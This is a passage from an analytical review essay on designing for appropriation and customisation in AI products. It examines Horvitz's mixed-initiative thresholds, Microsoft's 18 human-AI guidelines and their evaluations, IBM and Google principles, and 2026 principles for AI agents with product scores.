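Carroll calls the last step designing *from* appropriation, as the onCue team did when it added the typing box. Designing *for* appropriation means making the tool easy to adapt from the start. The two belong together because people often can't describe their needs in advance but show them in what they do. Other researchers disagreed and treated departures from the designers' intentions as a fault in how people used the tool.

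The cycle also affects when evaluators should study a tool. Once a tool is part of people's routines, they hardly notice it and are less likely to adapt it unless something breaks or changes. A fall in new uses may mean that people have found what they need. Carroll thought even a month was too short for a simple device, and reports that the software company Novell gave people up to six months to get used to the core of a new customer-management system.

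### Telling new habits from old ones

In *Designing for Appropriation: A Theoretical Account*, Tchounikine (2016) tries to explain where unforeseen uses come from. In this account, designers make an *artefact*, and a user turns it into an *instrument* by finding a purpose for it and developing a way of working with it. How the software is used depends on what the user thinks it is good for, which depends in turn on the user's job, habits and other tools.

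Tchounikine's main example is a program in which teachers plan group activities for a class. Teachers who tried it saw its intended use and others as well. One said, half joking, that it would be great for proving to a supervisor that they had prepared their lessons thoroughly. A teacher with that aim might plan lessons elsewhere and type them in afterwards. Usage logs would then show regular use of the program, even though the teacher hadn't used it to plan.

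Tchounikine sees three possibilities when someone changes a piece of software. The person may be fitting it to a way of working they already have, as the Athena staff did when they altered the new window manager to behave like the old one. They may be developing a new way of working. Or the change may be incidental, and may remain only because nobody bothers to undo it. An action can look the same in all three cases. One teacher always arranged the planning program's columns in a certain order, and only the remark "I always [model scenarios] this way" revealed that this was an old habit.

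In these terms, the man who typed into an empty document had found a purpose for onCue, and his extra steps showed a mismatch between that purpose and the software. Tchounikine expects such mismatches even when the design is good, because people's work and skills keep changing, so they are not simply signs of success or failure. The planning program illustrates this theory but doesn't prove it. Tchounikine thinks researchers need to follow a person over a long period to tell the three kinds of change apart, and leaves open how they should do it.

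## Microsoft's 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction

Designers must decide how a product will behave before they release it, so studies that follow people for months come too late for them. In 2019 Microsoft published 18 guidelines for designers of AI products. Eight of them match principles that Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz had published twenty years earlier.

### When a system should act on a guess

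In the 1990s, interface researchers disagreed about automation. Some built "agents", programs that watched what a person did and acted on their behalf. Others preferred to improve the tools that people operate themselves. Horvitz argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for combining the two approaches, so that either the person or the system could take the next step. His 12 principles include asking the user when the system is unsure of their goal, letting the user start or stop a service directly, and remembering recent interactions.

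Horvitz's example was LookOut, an assistant added to Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If LookOut went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check. If it couldn't find a specific time, it showed the most likely day, week or month instead.

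An unwanted calendar window is a nuisance, but so is having to do by hand what the system could have done. Horvitz's rule is to weigh the two by how likely each is. There are four possible outcomes, and each gets a value, or *utility*, between 0 and 1. For example:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | 1 | 0 |
| System waits | 0.4 | 1 |

Waiting is still worth 0.4 to a user who wants an appointment, because they can make it themselves. If *p* is the probability that the user wants one, the expected utilities are:

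- acting: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*
- waiting: 0.4 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.6*p*

These are equal when 1.6*p* = 1, so the system should act only if *p* is above 0.625. More generally, the threshold is the loss from an unwanted action divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to take a wanted action. Here that is 1 / (1 + 0.6).

The threshold changes with the situation. If the user wants an appointment and is in a hurry, waiting might be worth only 0.2, and the threshold drops to about 0.56. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar covers less of what the user is reading. If that raises the value of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.45. When the user is concentrating on something else, an interruption is more disruptive and the threshold rises.

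LookOut could also ask whether the user wanted an appointment. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but slower than doing what the user wants. Suppose asking is worth 0.8 when the user wants an appointment and 0.7 when they don't. With the values in the table, the system should wait if *p* is below about 0.43, ask if it is between 0.43 and 0.78, and act if it is above 0.78. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud. If the user ignored it, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

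LookOut came with default utilities, but users could customise how much initiative it took by changing them or setting the two thresholds directly. LookOut also personalised itself by recording which messages led the user to open the calendar, and it could learn how long they liked to read before it offered help. Horvitz doesn't report whether anyone changed the thresholds or whether LookOut saved people time. Few people probably changed them, given how often Project Athena staff put off changes whose benefits they couldn't estimate.

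### From 168 recommendations to 18

By 2019, researchers and companies had written a great deal of advice about AI interfaces, but it was scattered across many conferences, articles and internal documents. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, collected 168 recommendations from these sources and turned them into one list. Horvitz was a member of the team. They worked in five steps:

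1. Three team members sorted the 168 recommendations into 35 concepts.
2. The team dropped concepts that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI ("display output effectively"). This left 20.
3. Eleven team members spent an hour looking for examples of the 20 in 13 products and features. The team then merged guidelines that overlapped, removed some that rarely showed in an interface, and split one about starting, dismissing and correcting a service into three. This left 18.
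4. Forty-nine practitioners tried the 18 on other products, and the team reworded nine that had caused confusion.
5. Eleven experts compared the old and new wordings.

The team wanted each guideline to be a short instruction that began with a verb and had no conjunctions, so that a designer could clearly tell whether a product followed it. ("Update and adapt cautiously" kept its "and".)

They also preferred guidelines that people could check by looking at the interface, which excluded Horvitz's rule about weighing costs and benefits. Developers apply that rule inside the model, out of an inspector's view. An inspector can see that a program asks before acting, but not whether its threshold for asking is sensible.

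The final list has four groups, according to when each guideline applies. The examples below come from the 49 practitioners:

| When | Guideline | Example | Followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Make clear what the system can do | An activity tracker listed everything it measured | Yes |
| | 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | A navigation app didn't indicate how accurate its arrival times were | No |
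| During interaction | 3. Time services based on context | An email program sent notifications about unimportant messages | No |
| | 4. Show contextually relevant information | Searching for a film brought up that day's showings nearby | Yes |
| | 5. Match relevant social norms | An activity tracker told people to stand up even during meetings | No |
| | 6. Mitigate social biases | Autocomplete handled Western names better than others | No |
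| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation | A shop gave no way to ask for recommendations when none appeared | No |
| | 8. Support efficient dismissal | Saying "never mind" stopped a voice assistant | Yes |
| | 9. Support efficient correction | Drivers could drag a misplaced parked car to the right spot on a map | Yes |
| | 10. Scope services when in doubt | Autocomplete offered several words instead of inserting one | Yes |
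| | 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | A shop had a link explaining each recommendation | Yes |
| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions | A voice assistant set the same reminder twice | No |
| | 13. Learn from user behavior | A navigation app kept suggesting a highway that the driver avoided | No |
| | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | One click on a camera replaced all of a shopper's recommendations | No |
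| | 15. Encourage granular feedback | Users could mark an email as important if the program hadn't | Yes |
| | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | Disliking a song brought up a message that similar ones would appear less | Yes |
| | 17. Provide global controls | Users could only turn an email filter on or off | No |
| | 18. Notify users about changes | A music app's recommendations changed every week without explanation | No |

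Guidelines 7 and 8 deal with the two mistakes described in Horvitz's rule. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson, 2019), an article for designers, explains that a system may fail to start when the user expects it to or may start at the wrong time, so it should be easy to call up and to dismiss.

### What the practitioners found

The 49 practitioners were mostly researchers, designers and interns whom the team had recruited through mailing lists at a large software company. Each examined one AI feature of a product they already knew. There were 20 products, two from each of ten categories:

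- online shops
- navigation apps
- music recommenders
- activity trackers
- autocomplete
- social networks
- email
- voice assistants
- photo organisers
- web search

The team adapted heuristic evaluation to test the guidelines rather than the products, so participants looked for places where a feature followed each guideline as well as places where it didn't.

The participants produced 785 usable examples: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. These figures exclude 55 duplicates and 73 cases in which people had written "does not apply" only because they couldn't find an example. The team had also reclassified 20 "does not apply" answers as violations. One of these came from a participant who had found nothing to customise in the settings for autocomplete, which the team counted as a fault.

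Amershi and colleagues took the examples as evidence that the guidelines were relevant to many kinds of product. The figures support this, although participants reported no examples of guideline 10 in the social networks or of guideline 14 in the activity trackers. The figures don't show how good the products were, because participants were told to look for both successes and failures. They also don't show that following a guideline improves a product.

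The products often followed guidelines 1, 4 and 12. Guidelines 2, 11 and 17 were relevant but often violated, so users often weren't told how accurate a system was or why it behaved as it did, and lacked controls over it. Guidelines 3, 5 and 6 received the most "does not apply" answers. Guideline 3, on timing, didn't apply to many of the products because they acted only when the user asked. Participants disagreed about social bias in the same kind of product. One thought navigation directions couldn't be biased, while another noticed a bias towards healthy users in an app that didn't let people set their walking speed. Participants rated guidelines 5 and 6 the least clear, and the team suggested using evaluators from varied backgrounds.

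Some participants found guidelines 10 and 14 hard to judge in a single session, because they needed to know when the system was in doubt (guideline 10) and see how it changed over time (guideline 14). Guideline 13 is similarly hard to judge. One participant said an email program learned from behaviour, but could only guess that it used signs such as reading time and the length of replies. Someone who had never used the program would have had even less evidence. This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in customisation and personalisation, because their effects appear over time.

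Participants mistook one guideline for another in 56 cases. Eight of these mix-ups were between guidelines 1 and 11, seven between 12 and 13, and six between 15 and 17, then worded "Encourage feedback" and "Provide global controls". In those last six, participants confused feedback about a single item with a setting that affects everything. Several evaluators in the team's own earlier trial had similarly listed changes to settings as examples of correcting an error. Even usability specialists therefore had trouble telling a single correction from a lasting change, and only a lasting change counts as customisation.

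The 11 experts, who came from the same company, mostly preferred the new wording for eight of the nine revised guidelines. The exception was guideline 15, but the team kept its new wording because it was easier to tell apart from guideline 17. Nine of the 11 experts found those two easy to distinguish. Five had some difficulty telling guideline 1 from guideline 2.

### Customisation, but not unforeseen use

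Of the 18 guidelines, 13, 15 and 17 deal with fitting a system to its user. Guideline 13 is about personalisation, since the system learns from what people do. Guideline 17 is about customisation. Guideline 15 falls between the two, because a person who marks a song as disliked deliberately gives the system feedback, but the system works out what to change.

A manual setting may count against a product under one guideline and in its favour under another, which matters when an evaluator counts violations. One participant faulted a navigation app under guideline 13 because drivers had to tell it themselves to avoid highways. Another praised a competing app under guideline 17 for letting people set preferences for their directions. A designer could satisfy both guidelines by having the app learn a preference and letting the driver change it.

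The examples for guideline 17 are fairly modest. Microsoft's *Provide global controls* (2021) mentions turning on parental controls in a search engine and blocking a phone app from seeing the user's location. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot* (2024) applies the guideline to an AI assistant, whose users could choose between results from their work files and from the web, and between a creative, balanced or precise style. In each case people choose from options the designers prepared, which is surface customisation. A product could meet the guideline with a few switches, even if its users couldn't add their own rules or pass their settings to a colleague, the kind of sharing most people at Athena depended on.

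Guideline 14 also affects how much people customise. Many of Athena's staff changed their new window manager to make it behave like the old one. If its makers had limited disruptive changes, as guideline 14 recommends, staff would have had less to undo. A product that follows this guideline may therefore be customised less, and an evaluator who took frequent customisation as a sign of success would rate it lower.

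None of the 18 guidelines is about whether people can use a tool for purposes its designers hadn't planned, though some would help indirectly. Explaining why a system did something (guideline 11) and what a user's action will change (guideline 16) makes its workings more visible, which Dix also recommended. But the list has nothing like his advice to leave some elements without a fixed meaning, let users connect parts in their own way, or redesign a tool around what people have done with it.

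The way the team made the list probably explains much of this. The advice they collected was mostly about systems that guess wrongly, interrupt people or change unexpectedly. They also discarded advice that wasn't specific to AI, and advice to support unforeseen uses would apply to spreadsheets too. The test couldn't easily have revealed the gap, because each participant examined one feature with a known purpose. Someone checking whether a voice assistant can create a reminder has no reason to record that a family uses reminders to leave each other jokes.

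Guideline 1 might discourage unforeseen uses. A list of what a system can do helps newcomers get started, but people may take it as the full list of what is worth trying. The practitioners' test wasn't designed to check for this.

### Do people prefer products that follow the guidelines?

The 2019 test showed that practitioners could recognise the guidelines in real products, but not whether users would care. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. In a *factorial survey*, researchers write short scenarios that differ in chosen ways and ask people to respond to them.

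The team ran 18 surveys, one for each guideline. Participants read about two fictional products, Kelso and Ione, which were the same except that one followed the guideline and the other violated it. Some participants read that both products worked well most of the time, and others read that both worked well only sometimes. They rated each product on qualities such as trust, usefulness and feeling in control, then chose the one they would rather use and explained why.

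Two surveys failed because participants didn't notice the difference the researchers had intended. For guideline 2, one product offered designs that "you might like" and the other offered designs that "you will like". More than a third of participants couldn't tell them apart. For guideline 16, one product was supposed to hide the effect of clicking a button, but the button briefly changed colour, and most participants reasonably took this as feedback.

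In the 16 surveys that worked, 87% of the 1,043 participants preferred the product that followed the guideline. The figures for the three guidelines closest to customisation were similar:

- For guideline 13, 82% preferred a presentation program that learned which designs they liked.
- For guideline 15, 91% preferred a spreadsheet program that let them give feedback on the charts it suggested.
- For guideline 17, 89% preferred an email program in which they could mark certain contacts as important.

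Guideline 4 had the lowest figure, 61%. One product defined acronyms according to the user's workplace and document, while the other always gave the same list from a popular dictionary. Some people wanted to see every definition, and others worried about errors or about how much information the program had. For guideline 5, most of the 69 participants preferred a writing assistant that began its suggestions with "Consider using", but 13 liked the one with the message "You made a mistake."

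Li and colleagues warn against comparing these percentages across guidelines, because each survey described a different product or feature. The 87% is an average over 16 pairs of descriptions, so it is only a rough guide to how people would respond to other products. An average can also hide differences between users. In *Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) argue that designers need to know about these differences to serve people equitably. They divided data from 1,016 participants by five cognitive styles, including attitudes to risk.

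People can also prefer a product without rating it much more highly. With guideline 17, the effects on feeling in control, trust and usefulness were all small by the usual standards. Four participants who had read that the email program only sometimes worked well worried that it might make mistakes even with the setting. One expected the program without the setting to fail, so would have checked it more closely.

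Participants also judged the products by what the descriptions led them to expect. In the survey on guideline 11, 64 of 65 participants preferred the product that was said to explain its recommendations, and they trusted it more, although they never saw an explanation. In the survey on guideline 15, 21 of 66 participants preferred the product with the feedback option because they thought it would learn from their feedback, so an option that had no effect might have been just as popular.

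The surveys are therefore good evidence that people like the idea of these features, but weaker evidence that the features help. The descriptions left out most of what put people off customising at Athena, such as the time it takes and the risk of breaking something. Someone who prefers an email program that lets them mark important contacts may never mark any. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reading about a product can't replace using it, and recommend the method for early design decisions, before a team has built anything.

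### The HAX Toolkit and generative AI

Product teams at first had trouble putting the guidelines into practice. Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story* reports that they often found problems late in development, when changes were expensive, and struggled to choose among the many ways of following a guideline. Microsoft responded with the Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit, which added three tools to the guidelines:

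- The workbook helps designers, engineers and data scientists decide together which guidelines matter most for their product. Microsoft developed it with more than 40 practitioners.
- The design library collects examples and reusable solutions. At its launch it had 33 solutions covering eight of the 18 guidelines.
- The playbook generates likely failures for a type of product so that teams can plan for them. For a search engine that takes spoken questions, these include background noise and mistakes in transcription.

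Microsoft's *New toolkit aims to help teams create responsible human-AI experiences* describes the playbook as a way to plan for unforeseen errors. None of the tools at launch helped teams plan for unforeseen uses. The announcement includes praise from several people who had tried the toolkit, but no comparison with teams that hadn't. One designer said her client's customers had expected the client's product to learn from its mistakes, although nobody had built it to do so. Some participants in the surveys by Li and colleagues made a similar assumption.

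Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* presents the guidelines as a way to start conversations between designers and engineers, not as a simple checklist, and acknowledges that teams will sometimes have to favour one guideline over another. This matters if evaluators want to score products against the guidelines, because a product that follows 15 of the 18 isn't necessarily better than one that follows 12.

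The products in the 2019 test predate generative AI. They recommended songs, filtered email, counted steps and completed words, but none could write a report or carry out a long task from a written request. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* still uses the 18 guidelines and now includes examples from its Copilot assistants, so the company evidently thinks the guidelines apply to generative AI too. Many probably do, since people still need to correct mistakes and dismiss help they don't want, but the 785 examples from the 2019 test can't establish this.

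Guideline 1 is harder to follow with a general assistant, because its makers can't list everything it can do. Guideline 17 also applies differently, because users can now write standing instructions in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. Other researchers have since written guidelines for generative AI, and the 2026 principles for agents extend this work to systems that carry out tasks themselves.

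## Later guidelines for generative AI and AI agents

Researchers at IBM published principles for generative AI products in 2024, and others have since written principles for AI agents. These newer lists have more advice on sharing control with users than Microsoft's guidelines do, but they still have very little on letting people use a tool for new purposes.

### IBM's principles for generative AI

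With generative AI, people describe the result they want and the model decides how to produce it. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* that users therefore have less control than they do with ordinary software. The same request can also produce a different result each time, which Weisz and colleagues call *generative variability*. A user who gets a poor picture may have made no mistake, and repeating the request may be enough to get a better one.

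Weisz and colleagues thought that some of Microsoft's guidelines suited such products badly. For example, a person who just wants a good picture may not care why the system drew it that way. They proposed six principles:

- Design responsibly: solve a real problem for users and limit harm.
- Design for mental models: help people understand how to work with the system.
- Design for appropriate trust and reliance: help people judge when to rely on an output.
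- Design for generative variability: help people handle several different outputs.
- Design for co-creation: let people influence the process and edit the results.
- Design for imperfection: help people notice and fix outputs that fall short.

Each principle has four strategies. Those for co-creation are to help users write good requests, offer general settings such as the number of results, add controls specific to the task, and let both the user and the system edit the output. Most of these affect only one result, so they support customisation only if the product saves the settings. Another strategy, "Teach the AI system about the user", covers both customisation and personalisation, because a product could follow it by letting people enter their preferences or by learning from their behaviour.

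The strategy "Expose or limit emergent behaviors" deals directly with unforeseen use. Designers decide whether to show users what the model can do beyond the intended use or to restrict it. Suppose the model behind a bank's help service can also draft complaint letters to other companies. The bank could block letter-writing, or advertise it and so make it an intended use. Either decision lowers the count of unforeseen uses, but only blocking makes the product less useful.

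Weisz and colleagues developed the principles in four rounds. They reviewed earlier research, then collected comments from a workshop and from designers at IBM. In the third round, 18 IBM practitioners worked in pairs, and each pair spent about an hour examining one of nine products, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and GitHub Copilot. They first looked for examples of each principle with its strategies hidden, to avoid steering them. At the end they listed any features that no principle covered. This made them more likely to notice gaps than working through a finished list would have.

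The 18 practitioners didn't assess "Design responsibly", the principle that includes the advice on emergent behaviours, because outsiders can't see how a team made its decisions. In the fourth round, two product teams tried the principles in their own design work. All this is reasonable evidence that designers can understand and apply the principles, but it doesn't show that people who use the resulting products are better off.

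### Google's guidebook

Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team published the *People + AI Guidebook* in May 2019, the same month that Microsoft published its guidelines, and updated it in 2021. It contains chapters, worksheets and case studies. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) found that the guidelines from Google, Apple and Microsoft differed greatly in structure and emphasis, and that only Microsoft explained how it had developed and tested its own.

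The chapter on control, Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control*, starts from the view that no AI product will suit every user every time. Designers should therefore let people adapt the output, edit it or turn the AI off. The chapter also describes when people tend to want control:

- They enjoy the task.
- They feel personally responsible for the outcome.
- The stakes are high, as with health or money.
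- They have a creative vision that is hard to put into words.

People are more willing to hand over tasks that are unpleasant, unsafe or beyond their abilities. So a user who customises an agent to do less may understand the agent well but enjoy doing the work themselves.

Google PAIR also recommends letting people erase or change their earlier feedback and reset the model to its non-personalised state. This goes further than Microsoft's examples of global controls, because users can undo what the system has learned about them. Being able to undo this matters because systems often misinterpret feedback. In one of the chapter's examples, a person wants more videos about parenthood, but the model takes their feedback as a request for more videos by the same creator.

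Google has been revising the guidebook to cover generative AI. Its conference session *People-centered AI* offered advice on generative products from the "recently updated" guidebook. But Czerna (2026), in *The rulebook for designing AI experiences*, says that Google has begun the revision and that it still raises more questions than answers. Czerna also reports that traffic to the guidebook rose by 560% between February and August 2023, as generative products spread.

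*Principles for AI design by PAIR* (Design Principles FTW, 2025) reproduces five newer principles from the guidebook on a website that collects such lists. The first is to choose a level of user autonomy that suits the task, the person's expertise and the effort of steering the system. The second includes a warning that people may use a growing product for "unexpected tasks", so teams should test it on realistic uses as early as possible. According to the third, new uses may also bring new risks. Google's advice treats unforeseen use mainly as something to prepare for, and doesn't suggest, as Dix did, that a new use might be a sign of a good product.

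### How practitioners use the guidebook

*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 31 people who had used Google's guidebook. They were mostly designers and product managers, from 23 teams in 14 organisations, and 16 of them worked at Google. Participants described using the guidebook for design decisions, as the researchers had mainly expected, but many had also used it to teach colleagues, win arguments and write their own guidelines.

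One participant used the guidebook's lessons in a talk to 60 to 80 designers and product managers. Others drew on its chapters for internal courses. A product manager said that without principles to refer to, a discussion about a feature could come down to "everyone's personal preference or opinion". All four user researchers cited the guidebook as they would published research, and one found that this helped when data scientists doubted her team's interviews.

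Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, using Google's as a reference. One designer of medical software said that however good a guidebook was, her team would still need an "appropriation step" to pick out what was relevant. Another designer said that when unsure, a voice assistant should confirm what it heard, while a chatbot should offer several options.

This adaptation is hard to interpret, as it is with software. Teams may have adapted Google's guidebook because it was clear and flexible. But they also complained that its examples were too few and too focused on consumer products, so some of their internal guidelines were workarounds for that gap. Evaluators may therefore find that a product follows its own team's rules closely but does badly against a general list of guidelines.

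Participants also said the guidebook was better for improving an existing design than for deciding what to build. One product manager described a data science team that was trying to predict when a search would finish loading all its results. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three results. Several participants had worked on projects that failed because nobody wanted the product, a problem that guidelines about correcting errors or explaining results would not have solved.

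Most participants thought the guidebook had improved their products, but several struggled to measure this. The study can't establish whether it did, because it relies on participants' memories and includes only people who already used the guidebook, which excludes anyone who opened it once and never returned. Google also funded the research, and two of the researchers had helped to develop guidelines of this kind, although they didn't conduct the interviews.

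### Apple's advice to developers

Apple's 2019 guidelines for machine learning, which Yildirim and colleagues quote, included giving people "familiar, easy ways to make corrections". Apple's Human Interface Guidelines now have a separate page on generative AI. Apple lists that page as further reading for *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers who build apps on the language model in Apple's devices.

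WWDC Notes' summary of the talk *Explore prompt design and safety for on-device foundation models* distinguishes instructions from prompts. An instruction sets how the model should behave for the rest of a session, while a prompt is a single request, so a user's prompt is customisation only if the app saves it. Developers can let users write prompts, and they should assess the risks specific to their app.

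Czerna finds that Microsoft, Google and IBM share several concerns, including openness about a system's limits and letting users control and correct it. IBM's team reviewed Microsoft's and Google's guidelines before writing its own and modelled its practitioner test on Microsoft's. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the advice is fairly robust than Czerna suggests, since she treats the three companies' work as independent.

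### Fourteen principles for AI agents

Agents raise further questions about control, because they can take many steps before the user sees a result. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, by Haiyi Zhu and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that developers should judge agents by how they work with people as well as by task benchmarks. The paper points out that agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose from about 20% to over 90% in 18 months, yet maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass such tests. The benchmark therefore misses something, but that may be the quality of the code rather than how agents work with people.

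Zhu and colleagues based their principles on earlier research. In April 2026 they searched the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, for papers published since 2019 with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title. They found 216 records, 211 of which had the full text. They kept 168 after reading the titles and abstracts, and 106 after reading those papers in full. They excluded papers for reasons such as involving no human users or giving no evidence for their claims.

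The team sorted the findings into 15 themes and turned these into principles. They later dropped one that was about how designers work rather than how an agent behaves. The remaining 14 belong to four stages, much like Microsoft's:

| Stage | Principle | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Set accurate expectations | Explain what the agent is for, what it can do and where it falls short |
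| | 2. Calibrate anthropomorphism to task and context | Make the agent only as humanlike as the task requires |
| | 3. Establish clear relational framing | Make clear whether it is, say, an assistant or a companion |
| During interaction | 4. Negotiate shared control | Shift control with the task and its risks, and let users override the agent |
| | 5. Make intent transparent | Show reasoning and plans in as much detail as the user needs |
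| | 6. Use appropriate social cues | Be warm enough to work with, without inviting too much trust |
| | 7. Manage proactive initiative | Respond by default, and interrupt only when it matters |
| Over time | 8. Adapt to user state dynamically | Track preferences and trust through behaviour |
| | 9. Capture user goals and values in memory | Remember what users want as well as what they did |
| | 10. Actively prevent unhealthy dependency | Protect users' autonomy and skills |
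| | 11. Maintain behavioral consistency | Behave predictably, so that users can allow for errors |
| When things go wrong | 12. Support shared repair | Share the work of clearing up misunderstandings |
| | 13. Tailor recovery to failure type | Concentrate on the most costly errors |
| | 14. Combine cognitive and affective repair | Explain what went wrong and acknowledge the mistake |

Principle 4 is the closest to customisation, because a lasting change to how much an agent does by itself would count as customising it. But none of the 14 principles is about letting users write standing instructions, connect their own tools, share their settings or find new purposes for an agent. This is surprising, since coding agents such as Claude Code already let people write instruction files.

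Principle 8 favours personalisation. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Newman and colleagues, who found that the preferences people state at the start of a session often differ from what they then do, and change over time. An instruction file is a list of stated preferences, some of which may be months old, so it could have the same problem. But a person can read and correct an instruction file more easily than what an agent has inferred from their behaviour.

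Principle 11 draws on experiments in which people coped better with systematic errors than with random ones. If an agent always makes the same mistake, people can learn to compensate for it. Counting customisations would not measure this learning, which is half of what Mackay called co-adaptation.

The amount of evidence varies between principles. Principle 12 is based mainly on research by Foosherian and colleagues (2022), who compared three ways of handling misunderstandings between a person and a conversational agent. People most liked it when they and the agent shared the effort of learning each other's phrasing. They liked it less when only the agent adapted, and least when only they did.

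### How nine products scored

The three evaluators who rated the nine agents were themselves among the four researchers. After trying each agent as new users, they returned to it to see how it adapted and dealt with errors. For each principle that applied, a product could score from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). These were some of the average scores:

| Product | Purpose | Average |
|---|---|---|
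| ChatGPT | General | +1.14 |
| Claude Chat | General | +0.64 |
| Claude Code | Coding | +0.43 |
| Ash | Mental health | −0.20 |
| Pine AI | Personal finance | −0.25 |
| Consensus | Academic search | −0.31 |
| Character.ai | Companionship | −0.36 |

The other two, the general agent Manus and the design tool Claude Design, scored in between. Across all nine products, preventing unhealthy dependency averaged −1.22, and remembering goals and values averaged −0.50. The products did best on principles for behaviour during an interaction. They also did fairly well on the initial stage, except for making clear what kind of relationship the agent offers, which averaged −0.67.

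Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents for emotionally sensitive or high-stakes uses are the least aligned with the principles. They want such products to be required to prevent dependency, make intent transparent and set accurate expectations. The score for dependency was low, averaging −1.22 over nine products, which means that the problem went well beyond companion apps.

The comparison between types of product is much less reliable. Most types had only one product, so a low score for Ash can't show that mental health agents in general do badly. Few people are likely to become emotionally attached to Consensus, a search engine for research papers, but it scored about as low as Character.ai. The average also gives every principle equal weight, including the three that Zhu and colleagues think should be requirements, so a companion app could make up for encouraging dependency by being warm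 and consistent.

The researchers were also testing their own principles, and they revised some of the wording after seeing how it worked on these products. The paper's chart gives one evaluator's rating for each product and principle and doesn't show how far the three evaluators agreed. If one of Claude Chat's 14 ratings changed from "followed" to "violated", its average would fall by 0.29, which is more than its lead over Claude Code.

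Some principles were hard to inspect. The evaluators judged that principle 13, on recovery from different failures, applied to only four of the nine products, because they could rarely observe a failure without deliberately causing one. They could look for features that encourage dependency, but couldn't see whether anyone became dependent. The products have also changed since early 2026, so the scores are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a current ranking.

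### Objections to the principles for agents

Zhu and colleagues respond to three likely criticisms. One is that many of the 106 papers are about older agents that followed scripts or rules, whereas current agents can hold open-ended conversations and use tools. They reply that the principles depend on the relationship between a person and an agent, not on the agent's technology, and are even more necessary for more capable agents.

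This is persuasive for broad advice, such as telling users what an agent can't do, but less so for specific findings about what people prefer. Language models understand most ways of phrasing a request, so users may no longer want to share the effort of learning each other's phrasing.

The search also covered only one database and relied on a few words in the title, so it would have missed a paper about a "coding assistant" or a "chatbot" unless the title also contained the search terms. The largest named fields in the final set were negotiation, education and health. Research on how programmers use and customise coding agents could therefore be largely absent, which may help explain why the principles don't include customisation.

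Another criticism is that design principles are too vague to guide technical work. Zhu and colleagues agree that principles aren't enough by themselves, but argue that they can help developers decide what to measure. For shared control, an evaluator could check whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect an agent's actions. For dependency, they could look for *sycophancy* (flattering users or agreeing with them to please them), exaggerated claims and unclear boundaries. These checks are much more precise than the principles, and an outside team could use them to repeat the ratings, although the paper doesn't report anyone doing so.

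The third criticism is that human control will make agents less autonomous and so less efficient. Zhu and colleagues answer that the right amount of autonomy depends on the situation, and that asking for confirmation is often part of being useful. They cite You and colleagues (2025), whose work on a tool for designers suggests that the agent should lead when introducing goals and people should lead when refining the result. But the principles don't include a way to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Horvitz's rule for weighing the two kinds of mistake provides one, but somebody has to supply the values it uses.

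### What people want from agents at work

In *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction*, Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026) asked people what they wanted from AI agents in a business. The researchers work at SAP, which makes business software. They held an hour-long workshop for people who already knew AI agents, then combined the results with ideas from seven publications to produce eight principles. People at another workshop ranked the principles in a paper survey. The researchers then held twelve interviews to explore the reasons for the rankings.

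| Principle | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| A human is always in control | 65% |
| The agent is reliable, safe and robust | 60% |
| It protects data and follows company rules on data | 45% |
| It is aware of the user's context | 45% |
| It is transparent and explains its output | 40% |
| It works with the company's other software | 40% |
| It acts as a collaborative partner | 15% |
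| It is responsive and intuitive | Chosen least often |

People also assessed more specific requirements under each principle. Of those surveyed, 95% wanted a human to confirm any critical business decision before the agent carried it out. Interviewees gave examples such as choosing a supplier or spending above a set limit. They wanted to start and guide the work without managing every step. But only 40% of those surveyed required that a human always be accountable for what an agent does.

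Almost all respondents (95%) wanted to be able to add specialised agents to a piece of work and remove them, which is the result most relevant to customisation. Yet only 15% put the principle that includes this requirement, "collaborative partner", in their top three. These figures are compatible because someone can want a feature and still care more about privacy. But they show how much the apparent demand for customisation depends on whether a survey asks people to approve of features or to choose between them.

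Interviewees ranked ease of use last among the principles, although they said that people would abandon a slow or clumsy agent however good its output was. They may have taken ease of use for granted. A ranking based on actual use might be different.

This survey is modest evidence. Many of its percentages are multiples of five, which suggests a group of about 20 people. The top-three shares also add up to more than 300%, although each person could pick only three. The interviewees were specialists in software, data science and products, so they may not represent office staff who have an agent chosen for them. Paimann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the framework in real workplaces and that its principles overlap.

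### Dependency and deep adoption

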